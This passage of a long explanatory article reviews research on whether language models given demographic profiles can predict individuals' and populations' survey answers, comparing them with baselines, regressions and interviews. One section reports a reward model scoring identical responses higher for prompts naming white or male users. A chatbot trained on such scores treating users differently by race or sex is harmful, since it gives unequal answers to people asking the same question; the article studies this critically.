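But the better totals don't show that the model's predictions were accurate for each group. If they were, weighting each group by its size would have worked best. Giving all groups equal weight worked slightly better, and errors tended to be larger for the larger groups. The group sizes were also approximate, because the method multiplies the separate shares for each attribute as if age, education and religion were unrelated. The model generated the differing perspectives within each group, and the method counted them equally, although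 no one had measured how common each one was. The tests covered only populations, so they don't show whether any real person held a given perspective.

### When nobody asked for a guess

In all these methods, someone deliberately gives the model a group attribute. But a chatbot's answer depends on all the text it receives, so a name, a dialect or a mention of church choir could change the answer the way a backstory does. Training could strengthen this effect if the reward model scores the same response differently for different users.

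*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested whether a publicly available reward model scores a response differently depending on the race or sex mentioned in the prompt. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in that detail, generated 16 responses to each prompt, and scored every response under both versions. The same response scored about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt said "white" instead of "Black". The increase was nearly the same when the prompt indicated a man instead of a woman.

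The size of the bonus depended on the response. Responses written for white prompts gained 0.33 points when scored under the white version, while those written for Black prompts gained only 0.15. This difference matters because one common training method compares only responses to the same prompt, so a bonus that raised all their scores equally would have no effect. By the formula for reward models above, the 0.18-point gap would turn an even choice between the two kinds of response into one of about 54 to 46 in favor of the first when the user was white. For sex, the gap was 0.29 points, or about 57 to 43. Differences like these could teach a chatbot to give different answers to people who asked the same question.

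These prompts stated race and sex outright, so the test doesn't show that a name or a dialect would have the same effect. An assistant that saves facts between conversations could also bring a cue into a chat where the user never mentioned it. But an assistant can remember that the Texan goes to church without assuming that she wants her pastor's advice about the loan. To check for that assumption, a researcher would have to compare the assistant's answers with and without the saved fact.

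## How often does a model given only demographics match the actual person?

Park and colleagues compared models' guesses with the actual answers of 1,052 American adults. According to *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), the latest revision of their study found that models given only demographics matched 60.4 percent of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. People repeated 79.5 percent of their own answers on a retest, so the models' normalized accuracy was 76 percent.

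Neither percentage shows whether the demographics helped, because guessing the most common answer for everyone might have done just as well.

### What a fair test compares

A fair test scores each prediction against the same person's real answer, then sets that score beside three others.

- *The majority baseline* ignores the person. On a numerical scale, it gives everyone the average answer.
- *A simple regression* uses the same attributes and learns from other people's answers. It gives a rough measure of how much the attributes reveal.
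- *The same model without a profile* shows what the profile changed.

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) uses the first two comparisons. It scores the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, so a confident wrong guess scores worse than a less confident one.

Few studies have tested this. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 papers that used language models in place of human participants. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none reported a baseline that ignored the person. Ahn and colleagues ran that comparison on four public datasets. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the language model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. In two of the datasets, the model had a long record of each person's earlier survey answers, which is far more information than demographics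 alone.

This baseline arguably has an advantage, because it relies on surveying other people to find the average answer, while a language model can respond to a question that nobody has asked before. A model that loses to the baseline may therefore still be useful for new questions. But anyone who credits the model's success to the profiles has to show that it does worse without them.

### How much the attributes can explain

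Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, first analyzed ten datasets in which people had judged short texts, for example as toxic, polite or ironic. They used regression to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the reader's attributes, which in some datasets included attitudes.

The readers' attributes explained at most 10.6 percent of the variance in judgments, and less than 5 percent in seven of the ten datasets. The texts explained up to about 70 percent. For comparison, group membership explained 4 percent in the 60–40 example.

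Hu and Collier then asked six language models to predict individual judgments in four of the datasets, with and without the reader's profile. Adding the profile raised the share of variance that GPT-4's predictions explained from 3 to 5 percent on irony, but lowered it from 56 to 53 percent and from 16 to 12 percent on two toxicity datasets, and from 34 to 33 percent on politeness. Across all six models, profiles reduced the average size of the errors on the three tasks with a rating scale, but much of that gain came from weaker models whose predictions had been far off without a profile.

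The results were better for a political survey. Hu and Collier chose 21 questions and gave the models a shorter or longer profile of each of 600 respondents. None of the models had been trained on the survey's answers, but predictions from Tulu 2, one of the best, explained about 81 percent as much variance as a regression fitted to those answers. When the regression explained less than 10 percent of the variance, though, the model's predictions often explained almost none. Most of the text-judgment tasks fall in that range.

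### Learning about groups or recognizing people

Training a model on people's real judgments together with their demographics might improve these results. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using about 147,000 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 people. They trained versions of Llama 3, a small open model, on the text alone; the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; the text with an ID number for the rater; and the text with both the demographics and the ID.

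When the test used new texts but the same raters, demographics improved the predictions. The ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. When the test used raters who had not appeared in training, demographics hardly helped. If the model had learned how older women or college graduates tend to judge a text, it should have been able to apply that to new raters.

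Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographic profiles to identify individual raters, so they compared raters whose profile was unique in the test data with raters who shared a common one. The large gains were for raters with unique profiles, and there was no consistent gain for the others. If the training data contained only one Black woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, the model could learn her habits from her profile and would then apply them to the next woman with the same profile.

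An earlier study by Orlikowski and three colleagues, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), also found that demographics added nothing once a model knew who the rater was. Its title refers to the error Robinson described. The 2025 study got the same result when it tested combinations of attributes. The 2023 study had not tested these, so one could argue that its profiles were too coarse.

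Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), however, found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings while ID numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues could not explain why their own results differed, but suggested that the datasets or the model designs might be responsible. Their results also cast some doubt on jury learning, the system in which demographics accounted for about a third of the improvement. Gordon and colleagues did not test a version that was given the rater's identity but not the rater's groups, so part of that third may have come from recognizing individuals.

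### When a profile beats no profile

These experiments mostly compared a full profile with none. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five tasks, using five open models much smaller than the leading commercial systems. On four of the tasks, it measured agreement between the model's rating and each person's with a form of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

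Profiles helped most with toxicity, where eight attributes were available. The table shows each model's kappa. The third column is the average of the eight single-attribute results that Kamruzzaman and colleagues report.

| Model | No attributes | One attribute, on average | Best combination | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.271 | 0.231 |
| Llama | 0.275 | 0.251 | 0.299 | 0.258 |
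| Qwen | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.294 | 0.240 |
| Mistral | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.323 | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek | 0.100 | 0.064 | None beat 0.100 | 0.072 |

For four of the models, one to three attributes gave the best agreement. Three of those four combinations included an attitude, either political affiliation or how important religion was to the person.

On the other tasks, the benefits were less common.

- *Sentiment:* Three models improved modestly with some combination, and two did best with no profile.
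- *Politeness:* Only Gemma improved. With race in the prompt, kappa fell by about 0.10 for Llama (to 0.252) and by about 0.14 for DeepSeek (to 0.101).
- *Offensiveness:* Race helped Qwen and Mistral. No combination helped the other three.
- *Emotion:* The models had to name the emotion a person felt during an event. Knowing the person's age raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points and Qwen's by 3.8. Llama gained about one point from a longer profile, while every profile made Gemma and DeepSeek worse.

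At least one combination of attributes beat no profile in 13 of the 25 pairings of model and task, and the full set was never the best choice. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that too many attributes hurt. But eight attributes can form 56 sets of three and only one set of eight, and the best of 56 sets will usually beat a single set even if they differ only by chance. In the toxicity results, the full set did better than the average single attribute for every model. Compared with no profile, it made a statistically clear difference for only two models, helping Qwen and hurting DeepSeek. The results better support the conclusion that the right few attributes can help, but a developer would need real ratings to find out which they are.

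### Matching 2,012 people in Singapore

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They described each of the 2,012 people in Singapore's World Values Survey sample by 14 attributes, including age, religion, ethnicity, education and home language. The model simulated each person 30 times with a "slow" method, which asks a few questions at a time, and 30 times with a "fast" one, which asks them all at once. Eight questions were about the effects of immigration, and 19 were about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified.

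The simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.40 standard deviations with the slow method and 0.37 with the fast one. For example, real respondents rated divorce 4.14 on average, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always), while the fast method produced an average of 6.24. These errors are for the population and don't measure how well either method predicts individuals.

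To compare individuals, Lam and colleagues counted how often a simulated respondent gave exactly the same answer as the real person with that profile:

overlap = number of identical answers / number of questions

They call one minus this figure the "Jaccard distance", although the standard Jaccard measure has a different denominator. With the slow method, the overlap was about 40 percent on immigration and 41 percent on ethical questions. With the fast method, it was 41 and 43 percent. A near miss, such as 2 instead of 1 on the ten-point scale, counts as a complete miss.

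Lam and colleagues give no baseline, but their other figures allow an estimate for the immigration questions. Each question had three possible answers (disagree, hard to say and agree), so picking one at random would match the real person 33 percent of the time. A better comparison accounts for how common each answer was, which can be calculated from the average and standard deviation. Using the answers of another randomly chosen Singaporean would match about 40 percent of the time, and always giving the most common answer would match about half the time. Both figures are approximate because the data seem to include some codes for missing answers. On immigration, GPT-5.4 given 14 facts about a person did about as well as using a random Singaporean's answers, and worse than always giving the most common answer.

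Some of the errors were in the group's overall answers rather than in predictions about individuals. About nine in ten simulated respondents said it was hard to say whether immigration leads to social conflict, compared with roughly a quarter of real ones. Most real respondents disagreed that immigration gives asylum to refugees, but the slow method's simulated respondents mostly agreed.

The model's answers to the ethical questions matched people's answers 41 to 43 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a random choice among ten answers. At least 19 of the 41 to 43 percentage points came from seven questions about acts such as theft, bribery and terrorism. On these, the model chose 1, the bottom of the scale, for every person, regardless of profile. Most people also chose 1 for serious wrongs. For theft to average 1.33, at least about two-thirds of respondents must have answered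 1.

### What newer models changed

Hu and Collier's strongest model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Newer models might have learned more about people. Ahn and colleagues tested several of them with a measure that gives no credit for predicting the average answer. They subtracted each question's average from both the real and the predicted answers, then calculated how much of the remaining variation between people the predictions explained.

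With an empty profile, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10 percent of that variation. Adding demographics raised this to 2.19 percent, and a full record of the person's earlier surveys raised it to 4.44 percent. Four newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, explaining between 2.19 and 3.44 percent.

The most encouraging recent results concern groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 group differences in recent opinion surveys, asking whether a group was above or below the national figure. The models were right 79 to 83 percent of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right, compared with 77 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. When they predicted a difference, they got its direction right 87 to 88 percent of the time.

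A second group-level study, *Population Fidelity* (2026), is much less favorable. It compared models with a baseline that gives every demographic group the same overall average, and the baseline was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 comparisons. The two findings can both be true, because a model can get the direction of a difference right but exaggerate its size. If a group is 3 points above average and a model puts it 12 points above, the direction is right, but a guess of no difference would have been closer.

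*LLMs as survey respondents* (October 2026) tested three other recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on filling in missing survey answers, a task that does not depend on demographics alone. The models did not always beat a much simpler method based on how similar the questions are in meaning. Newer models have learned a good deal about how groups differ, but in Ahn and colleagues' tests that progress did not carry over to telling individuals apart.

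### Why party works so well

Vote choice is the main exception. In Hu and Collier's analysis of the 2012 presidential election, a regression on people's profiles explained 72 percent of the variance in votes, about seven times the highest figure for the text judgments. Argyle and colleagues had found that even GPT-3 predicted strong partisans' votes almost perfectly.

In both cases, the profiles included attitudes such as party. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues that separated the effect of attitudes from that of demographics. Adding party and ideology to the prompt reduced prediction errors, and demographics added little beyond them. This fits Kim and Zilinsky's finding that votes became far easier to predict once the model included a person's party.

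Party accounts for so much of the accuracy because asking which party someone identifies with is almost the same as asking how they will vote. The rule "people vote for their own party" would capture most of the benefit without a language model. The success shows that a model can use an informative fact when it has one, but it is little evidence of what the model could infer from age, sex or race.

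A political label also helps more with some questions than with others. The profiles in Wang's own study included people's position on a left–right scale and a general item on party affiliation, but did not name the party. The predictions still barely distinguished between people on 42 questions about trust, health, religion, immigration and other subjects. If a chatbot were told that the Texan whose daughter wants a loan is a Democrat, it could make a good guess about her vote, but the label would help much less in predicting whether she would lend the money.

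### Two causes of error

A wrong prediction can have two causes. The attributes may carry too little information for any model to do well, or the model may fail to use the information they carry, in which case a better model or prompt could help. A regression on the same attributes helps to distinguish the two. If the regression also fails, the attributes probably carry too little information, but if it succeeds where the language model doesn't, the language model isn't using information that the attributes carry.

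Wang made this comparison with the European Social Survey, using 685 people from each of 30 countries and two small open models. Within a typical country, the correlation between the models' predictions and real answers was at most 0.028, while a regression on five demographic attributes reached 0.210. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance explained, which can be compared with the results from Ahn and colleagues. Both methods in their two studies used long records of each person, not just demographics.

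| Test | Regression | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, European survey | 4.4% | Less than 0.1% |
| Ahn and colleagues, new studies | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Ahn and colleagues, repeated survey | 15.4% | 5.3% |

In all three tests, the data contained information that the language model did not use. The comparison favors the regressions, which had learned from other people's answers to the same questions. Still, some of the models' failures look fixable. Wang's models often misread scales that had only numbers, such as 0 to 10. On a set of 22 questions, describing the ends of the scale in words raised the typical correlation from 0.010 to 0.079. In one repeated run, 95 percent of the variation that a model produced within countries was random and so unrelated to who the respondent was.

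Other models use the profile, but it can make their predictions less accurate. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with groups of people who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. Adding a profile tended to move the predictions closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. The pattern appeared in models tuned to follow instructions but not in the untuned versions, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that the tuning is partly responsible. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that the attributes that best predicted people's ratings did not reliably improve the models' predictions.

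Correcting all of this would still leave the other cause, which is that no method that uses only a profile can distinguish two women who share it but answer differently. Random error accounts for some of these differences, but not most. In the repeated survey that Ahn and colleagues analyzed, about 61 percent of the variation between people was stable when they answered the same questions again about four weeks later, so people hold lasting opinions that their attributes do not reveal.

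If a better model used the five attributes as well as the European regression did, it would explain 4.4 percent of the variance instead of almost none. It would then be right about 60 percent of the time on an evenly split question, as in the 60–40 example. A more flexible method might find somewhat more in the same attributes, although Kim and Zilinsky's random forests predicted votes hardly any better than their simpler regressions.

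## What can a simulated population get right while getting its members wrong?

A pollster who wants to know how many people in a town support a new bus line doesn't need to be right about any one resident. Suppose 600 of the town's 1,000 residents support it, and a simulation assigns "yes" to 600 residents at random. It will label about 240 supporters as opponents and about 240 opponents as supporters. These errors cancel, so the simulation's total is correct even though it is wrong about nearly half the town.

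A silicon sample can therefore be useful even if it predicts individuals poorly. Jo gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how the state is likely to vote on a ballot measure that nobody has polled. A developer who wants a chatbot's answers to vary as much as a population's opinions do also doesn't need to know who holds which opinion.

### How well models reproduce averages

Some group-level results are encouraging. Wang reports that Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4 could predict the effects found in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a market research study in which Brand and colleagues had GPT-3.5 estimate what people would pay for extra storage and memory in a laptop. The model's estimates were 64 to 90 percent of the real figures.

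The better of the two small models in Wang's own study could barely tell individuals apart, but it reproduced the averages of the 30 countries in the European Social Survey better. The correlation between simulated and real averages was 0.44 on a typical question and about 0.80 for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system.

Nearly all of the model's success with averages came from including the country in the prompt. When the prompt gave only a person's sex, age and year of birth, the typical correlation was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and adding more facts about the person did not consistently improve it. The model seems to have produced one set of answers for each country and barely adjusted them for the individual.

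Wang got more accurate estimates without a language model by predicting each country's average from the real averages of its neighbors. This method ranked countries about as well as the model did, with a typical correlation of 0.55, but its typical error was 5.6 percent of the length of the scale, compared with 18 percent for the model. It works only where someone has surveyed the neighbors.

The model also ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11, the numbers on the scale ran against the direction of the question, and most of these reversals disappeared when Wang described the ends of the scale in words. Two studies that present their scales differently could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

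How well the model matched a country's averages did not indicate how well it predicted individuals there. It matched Switzerland's averages better than Israel's but predicted individuals slightly better in Israel. The two measures ranked 232 of the 435 possible pairs of countries in opposite orders, about as many as expected by chance.

### Training on real answers

Real survey data can improve the simulated spread considerably. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,229 questions from Pew's surveys. For each question, the training data gave the share of a group, such as people living in the South, who chose each answer. Some groups were ideological, so the labels included attitudes. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real shares P_H and the model's probabilities P_M:

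D = Σ P_H(y) log [P_H(y) / P_M(y)]

The divergence is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose, even if those people were a minority.

Suh and colleagues then tested the models on other Pew questions and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They compared predicted and real answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to make the two distributions match. The table shows the results for their largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

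| Prediction | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Model told the group, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Model trained on survey answers | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training cut the distance by 32 percent on the Pew questions and by 40 percent on the General Social Survey. The remaining distance is still about three times what sampling real people would produce. None of these rows is a baseline that gives every group the national shares, the kind of baseline that models rarely beat in *Population Fidelity*.

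Jo got a similar improvement with a model of only one billion parameters, reducing the average distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. But after Jo trained the same model on people's answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost some of its ability to write creatively.

Calibration takes fewer resources and corrects a model's output without changing the model. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues fitted a regression that converts a model's predicted share for an answer into a better estimate of the real share. If a model keeps predicting 60 percent where surveys find 25, the regression lowers such predictions. Across 15 models and three surveys, calibration improved the match between predicted and real distributions by 16.3 percent on average, and one to ten real distributions were often enough to fit the regression.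 Adding group attributes to the prompt did not consistently improve the match.

In some cases, though, the regression may have replaced the model's predictions instead of correcting them. Kambhatla and colleagues report detailed results for five models, each questioned in three ways. On the World Values Survey, with no group named in the prompt, these 15 combinations had very different scores before calibration, but afterward nine of them had the same score, 80.3 percent. This would happen if the regression gave every answer the same share regardless of the model's predictions.

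Calibration also improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others, because it applied the same regression to every group. Averaged over the five models, the match for Central Africa on a survey about science and health rose from 70 to 81 percent, while the match for Australia and New Zealand fell from 86 to 83 percent.

### Measuring who is missing

A silicon sample may match the real share of people giving each answer to every question and still contain no one who resembles a real person. Kumagae and Kaneko proposed a measure of this problem, the *respondent coverage gap*. They treat each respondent as a list of 100 answers. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers, with each question scaled so that the largest possible difference is 1.

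The measure is calculated in three steps.

1. For each real person, find the nearest simulated respondent, and take the 95th percentile of these distances. All but the most isolated 5 percent of real people have a simulated respondent at least that close.
2. Do the same with the nearest *other real person*.
3. Divide the first figure by the second.

RCG = d₉₅(real → simulated) / d₉₅(real → real)

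Suppose 95 percent of real people have another real person within a distance of 0.20, but 95 percent have a simulated respondent nearby only if the distance is widened to 0.25. The coverage gap is then 0.25 divided by 0.20, or 1.25. A value of 1 means that the simulated respondents represent real people as well as a second sample of real people would.

Kumagae and Kaneko used American respondents from the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They formed hundreds of groups defined by up to eight attributes, which in the election survey included party and ideology, and had six language models simulate 100 members of each group. They compared the models with three statistical methods that use no language model.

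| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models after calibration | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Two types of person, with answers drawn independently within each | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Real shares plus correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
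| A separate sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Drawing each answer independently ignores every connection between a person's answers, yet it covered the real population better than any of the six models did before calibration. Calibrating the models to each group's real answer shares made their coverage better than that of independent draws, but still worse than that of the other two statistical methods. Correcting the shares one question at a time doesn't give the simulated people more realistic combinations of answers.

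The statistical methods had a clear advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same respondents. In a fairer check on the larger groups, they fitted the methods to 100 other members of each group. The ranking hardly changed, although one model, Llama 3.3, tied with independent draws on the election survey. The statistical methods show how much a simulation could achieve with 100 real respondents. But they need real answers to every question, which the uncalibrated models didn't have, so they can't replace a model when nobody has asked the question yet.

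Larger models did somewhat better. On a smaller set of groups, GPT-5.4 scored 1.20 on the World Values Survey, compared with 1.27 for the smallest model in its family. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both very slightly beat independent draws on the election survey. Letting a small model reason before it answered also helped. Showing each model all of a simulated person's earlier answers, instead of up to three, narrowed the gap for every model on both surveys, and one model on each survey then clearly beat independent draws. But no model, in any setting, beat the method that used correlations between pairs of questions.

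Simulating more people was an inefficient way to improve the scores. Three of the models generated 10,000 respondents for each group, 100 times the number of real people in the comparison, and still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws reached 1.00 at that size.

### Too typical, or unlike anyone

A large coverage gap can arise in two ways. A model may cluster its simulated respondents around a few typical profiles, so that each resembles a real person but unusual people have no counterpart. Or it may generate respondents whose combinations of answers are unlike any real person's. To tell these apart, Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one, again divided by the distance between real people. When the coverage gap is above 1, a value below 1 for this second ratio indicates clustering, and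 a value above 1 indicates unrealistic combinations of answers.

Llama 3.3 clearly crowded its simulated people together. Its reversed ratio on the World Values Survey was 0.72, so its simulated people were closer to real people than real people were to one another, yet its coverage gap was among the largest. On the election survey, three other models had reversed ratios of 1.14 to 1.21, which means they produced people unlike any in the survey. GPT-5.4's ratio there was 0.84, compared with 1.19 for the smallest model in its family. GPT-5.4 covered the population better than the smaller model, but it crowded simulated people together instead of inventing ones unlike the real respondents.

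Common tests miss both problems. One test calculates each group's average answers and checks whether questions correlate across groups as they do in real data. Independent draws scored 0.994 on it, almost the same as real people. If you shuffled the answers to each question among a group's members, the group's averages, and therefore the score, would stay the same, even though hardly anyone would keep a plausible set of opinions.

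A pollster can ignore the sample's coverage gap when estimating support for a single policy, but not when estimating how many voters support both a carbon tax and gun rights, because that number depends on how often the same person holds both views.

### Which members disappear

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared language models' answers with Pew's surveys. As Wang summarizes their findings, models tuned on human feedback gave answers closest to those of wealthier, more educated and politically liberal Americans. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers varied less than real ones, changed with the wording of the prompt and gave different results in regressions.

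In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) had four models answer questions as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They also collected answers from 3,200 people, some writing as members of a group and others imitating a group they didn't belong to. The researchers could then check whether a model's answers were more like those of a group's members or those of its imitators.

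For several groups, the models sounded more like outsiders imitating group members than like the members themselves. When asked what life is like for a person with impaired vision, the models significantly resembled the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. For white people, they did so in 23 of 24. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect when the models judged whether a message was toxic, so the problem depends on the question.

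The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every group and measure. In 100 attempts, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five possible answer categories. When the models answered as non-binary people, their answers often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants gave more varied accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

Wang and colleagues trace both problems to training. People writing online rarely state which group they belong to, and text that mentions a group may well be written by outsiders. Training also rewards a model for producing likely text, which favors the most common view. They expect the problems to last as long as developers train models this way. Their prediction doesn't cover data that links people's identities to their own words, and Suh and colleagues' survey data is close to that kind.

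The four models date from 2023, but the loss of variety has persisted. Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporeans varied less than real ones on all 27 questions. On average, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was only about 23 or 24 percent of that of the real answers. The main exception was homosexuality, at 66 to 70 percent, and the researchers suggest that the model treated it as a live moral dispute in Singapore.

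The people missing from the simulation are mostly those who disagree with the rest of their group. Every simulated Singaporean rated seven acts 1, or never justifiable, on the ten-point scale. One was claiming government benefits without being entitled to them, which real Singaporeans rated 2.51 on average. Even if everyone who didn't choose 1 had chosen 10, they would have to make up at least 17 percent of the real sample to produce that average, and the true share was probably much higher.

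Kumagae and Kaneko found the same pattern across whole sets of answers. On the World Values Survey, Google's Gemma model came closer to the typical real person (the 50th percentile instead of the 95th) than independent draws did, with a distance of 1.14 versus 1.23. It did worse only for people far from the typical profile. A simulation of churchgoing Texans over 65 could describe most of them fairly well and still leave out unusual members, such as a retired union organizer who attends for the choir.

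It is less clear whether models also exaggerate the differences between groups. They can make a group's members too similar without doing so. Kambhatla and colleagues suspect that models do exaggerate these differences, partly because calibrated predictions varied less. But a regression usually pulls predictions toward the average, so this is weak evidence. In Wang's study of the European Social Survey, the differences between simulated countries were much too small, at most 28 percent of the real spread.

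### Partial remedies

Making the model's choices more random, by raising its temperature, is not an effective way to restore variety. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature until its sentences stopped making sense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's. In Kumagae and Kaneko's tests, changing the temperature moved the coverage gap by at most 0.033.

Asking a model for several perspectives at once is more promising. Kambhatla and colleagues matched real opinion better by asking a model what percentage of people would choose each answer than by asking it for one answer five times. The average scores before calibration were 80 and 64 percent. Like the perspectives that *Demographic Pluralism* generates for each group, these percentages can represent dissenters on a single question. But they aren't linked to individuals, so they can't show which dissenting views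 the same person would hold.

Changing how the prompt describes a person can help too. Wang and colleagues found that a name such as Darnell Pierre often produced answers closer to those of real Black men than the label "Black man" did, perhaps because names appear next to what people wrote themselves. The benefit was less consistent for white names. The researchers recommend leaving out race and gender when a designer only wants a wide range of reactions to a product. In most of the models, descriptions of random people, with details such as a pet or a favorite meal, produced at least as much variety as descriptions by race and gender.

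Many researchers would limit silicon samples to preparing for real surveys. Suh and colleagues suggest using them to test questions, check the planned analysis and identify groups that need a larger sample. Lam and colleagues would allow them for generating hypotheses, but not for claims about what Singaporeans think. Mistakes do less harm in a pilot because real people answer afterward. But a pilot is supposed to find questions that some respondents will misread or object to, and a simulation that leaves out dissenters is likely to miss those problems.

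## Does asking people about themselves predict them better than their groups do?

In most studies that compare the two, people's statements about themselves predict their other answers better than their group attributes do. For example, a retired union organizer who goes to church for the choir could correct a chatbot's assumptions about her in one sentence, if the chatbot asked. The gain ranges from about 11 percentage points to almost nothing, and seems to depend largely on how closely the statements relate to the question being predicted.

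### A few earlier answers

Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, compared how well people's groups and their own stated opinions predict their answers to Pew survey questions. They sampled 100 people for each of 15 topics, such as guns or privacy. They treated a fifth of each person's answers on the topic, up to 16, as known opinions and had GPT-3 predict the rest. In some versions, the prompt included only the known answers closest in meaning to the new question.

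| What the model knew | Exact answer correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 43% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% |
| Eight most relevant past answers | 52% |
| Demographics, ideology and all known answers | 51% |
| Demographics, ideology and eight most relevant answers | 54% |

Predictions based on eight of a person's answers, with no demographics, scored five points higher than predictions based on demographics and ideology together. Predictions based on only three answers scored 51 percent. Adding demographics and ideology to the eight answers raised the score by only two points.

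In one example, two Asian women were both political independents. The first thought violent video games contributed a fair amount to gun violence, and she never visited websites about guns. The second thought the games contributed little, and she sometimes visited such sites. The model had to predict how important each woman would say it is for gun owners with children to keep their guns unloaded. It predicted the same answer for both when given only their demographics, but correctly predicted that only the first would call it essential when given their opinions.

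Hwang and colleagues did not report a majority baseline, so their results show which information helps the model, but not how good the predictions are.

### Two hours of conversation

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) collected much more information about each person. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for two hours each, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked for their life stories and their views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions. To simulate a person, the researchers put that person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt.

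The simulations gave the same answer as the real person on 68.85 percent of 177 questions from the General Social Survey. Participants repeated 81.25 percent of their own answers two weeks later. Normalized for that consistency, the simulations' accuracy was 85 percent. Simulations based on age, gender, race and political ideology reached a normalized accuracy of 71 percent, or about 58 percent before normalizing. Simulations based on a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better on the survey, at 70 percent, but predicted personality scores much better than the demographic ones did.

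The two-hour interviews improved predictions of people's survey answers more than predictions of their choices with money. In five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the interviews did not significantly reduce the size of the prediction errors.

Much of the interview was unnecessary. Normalized accuracy on the survey was still 79 percent with a random 80 percent of each transcript removed. Bullet-point summaries of the full transcripts reached 83 percent, so the benefit came mostly from what people said rather than how they said it.

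In the revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviews predicted people's answers only slightly better than surveys, at 83 percent against 82, and the two together reached 86 percent. The first version had found a larger advantage for interviews. For 100 participants, it tested simulations built from survey answers, personality tests and game choices, leaving out everything in the same category as the question to be predicted, and these reached 76 percent. Demographics alone reached 71 percent in the first version and 74 in the revised one, so the advantage of interviews over demographics also shrank, from 14 normalized points to nine.

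### Five hundred answers and a very small gain

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one real person so that it can answer for them. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions covering demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, which had taken about 145 minutes to answer. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and gave the twins the same tasks. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether participants would share a misleading article or accept an algorithm's role in hiring.

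Accuracy here is one minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so near misses get partial credit. Predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the predictions distinguish one person from another on the same question.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
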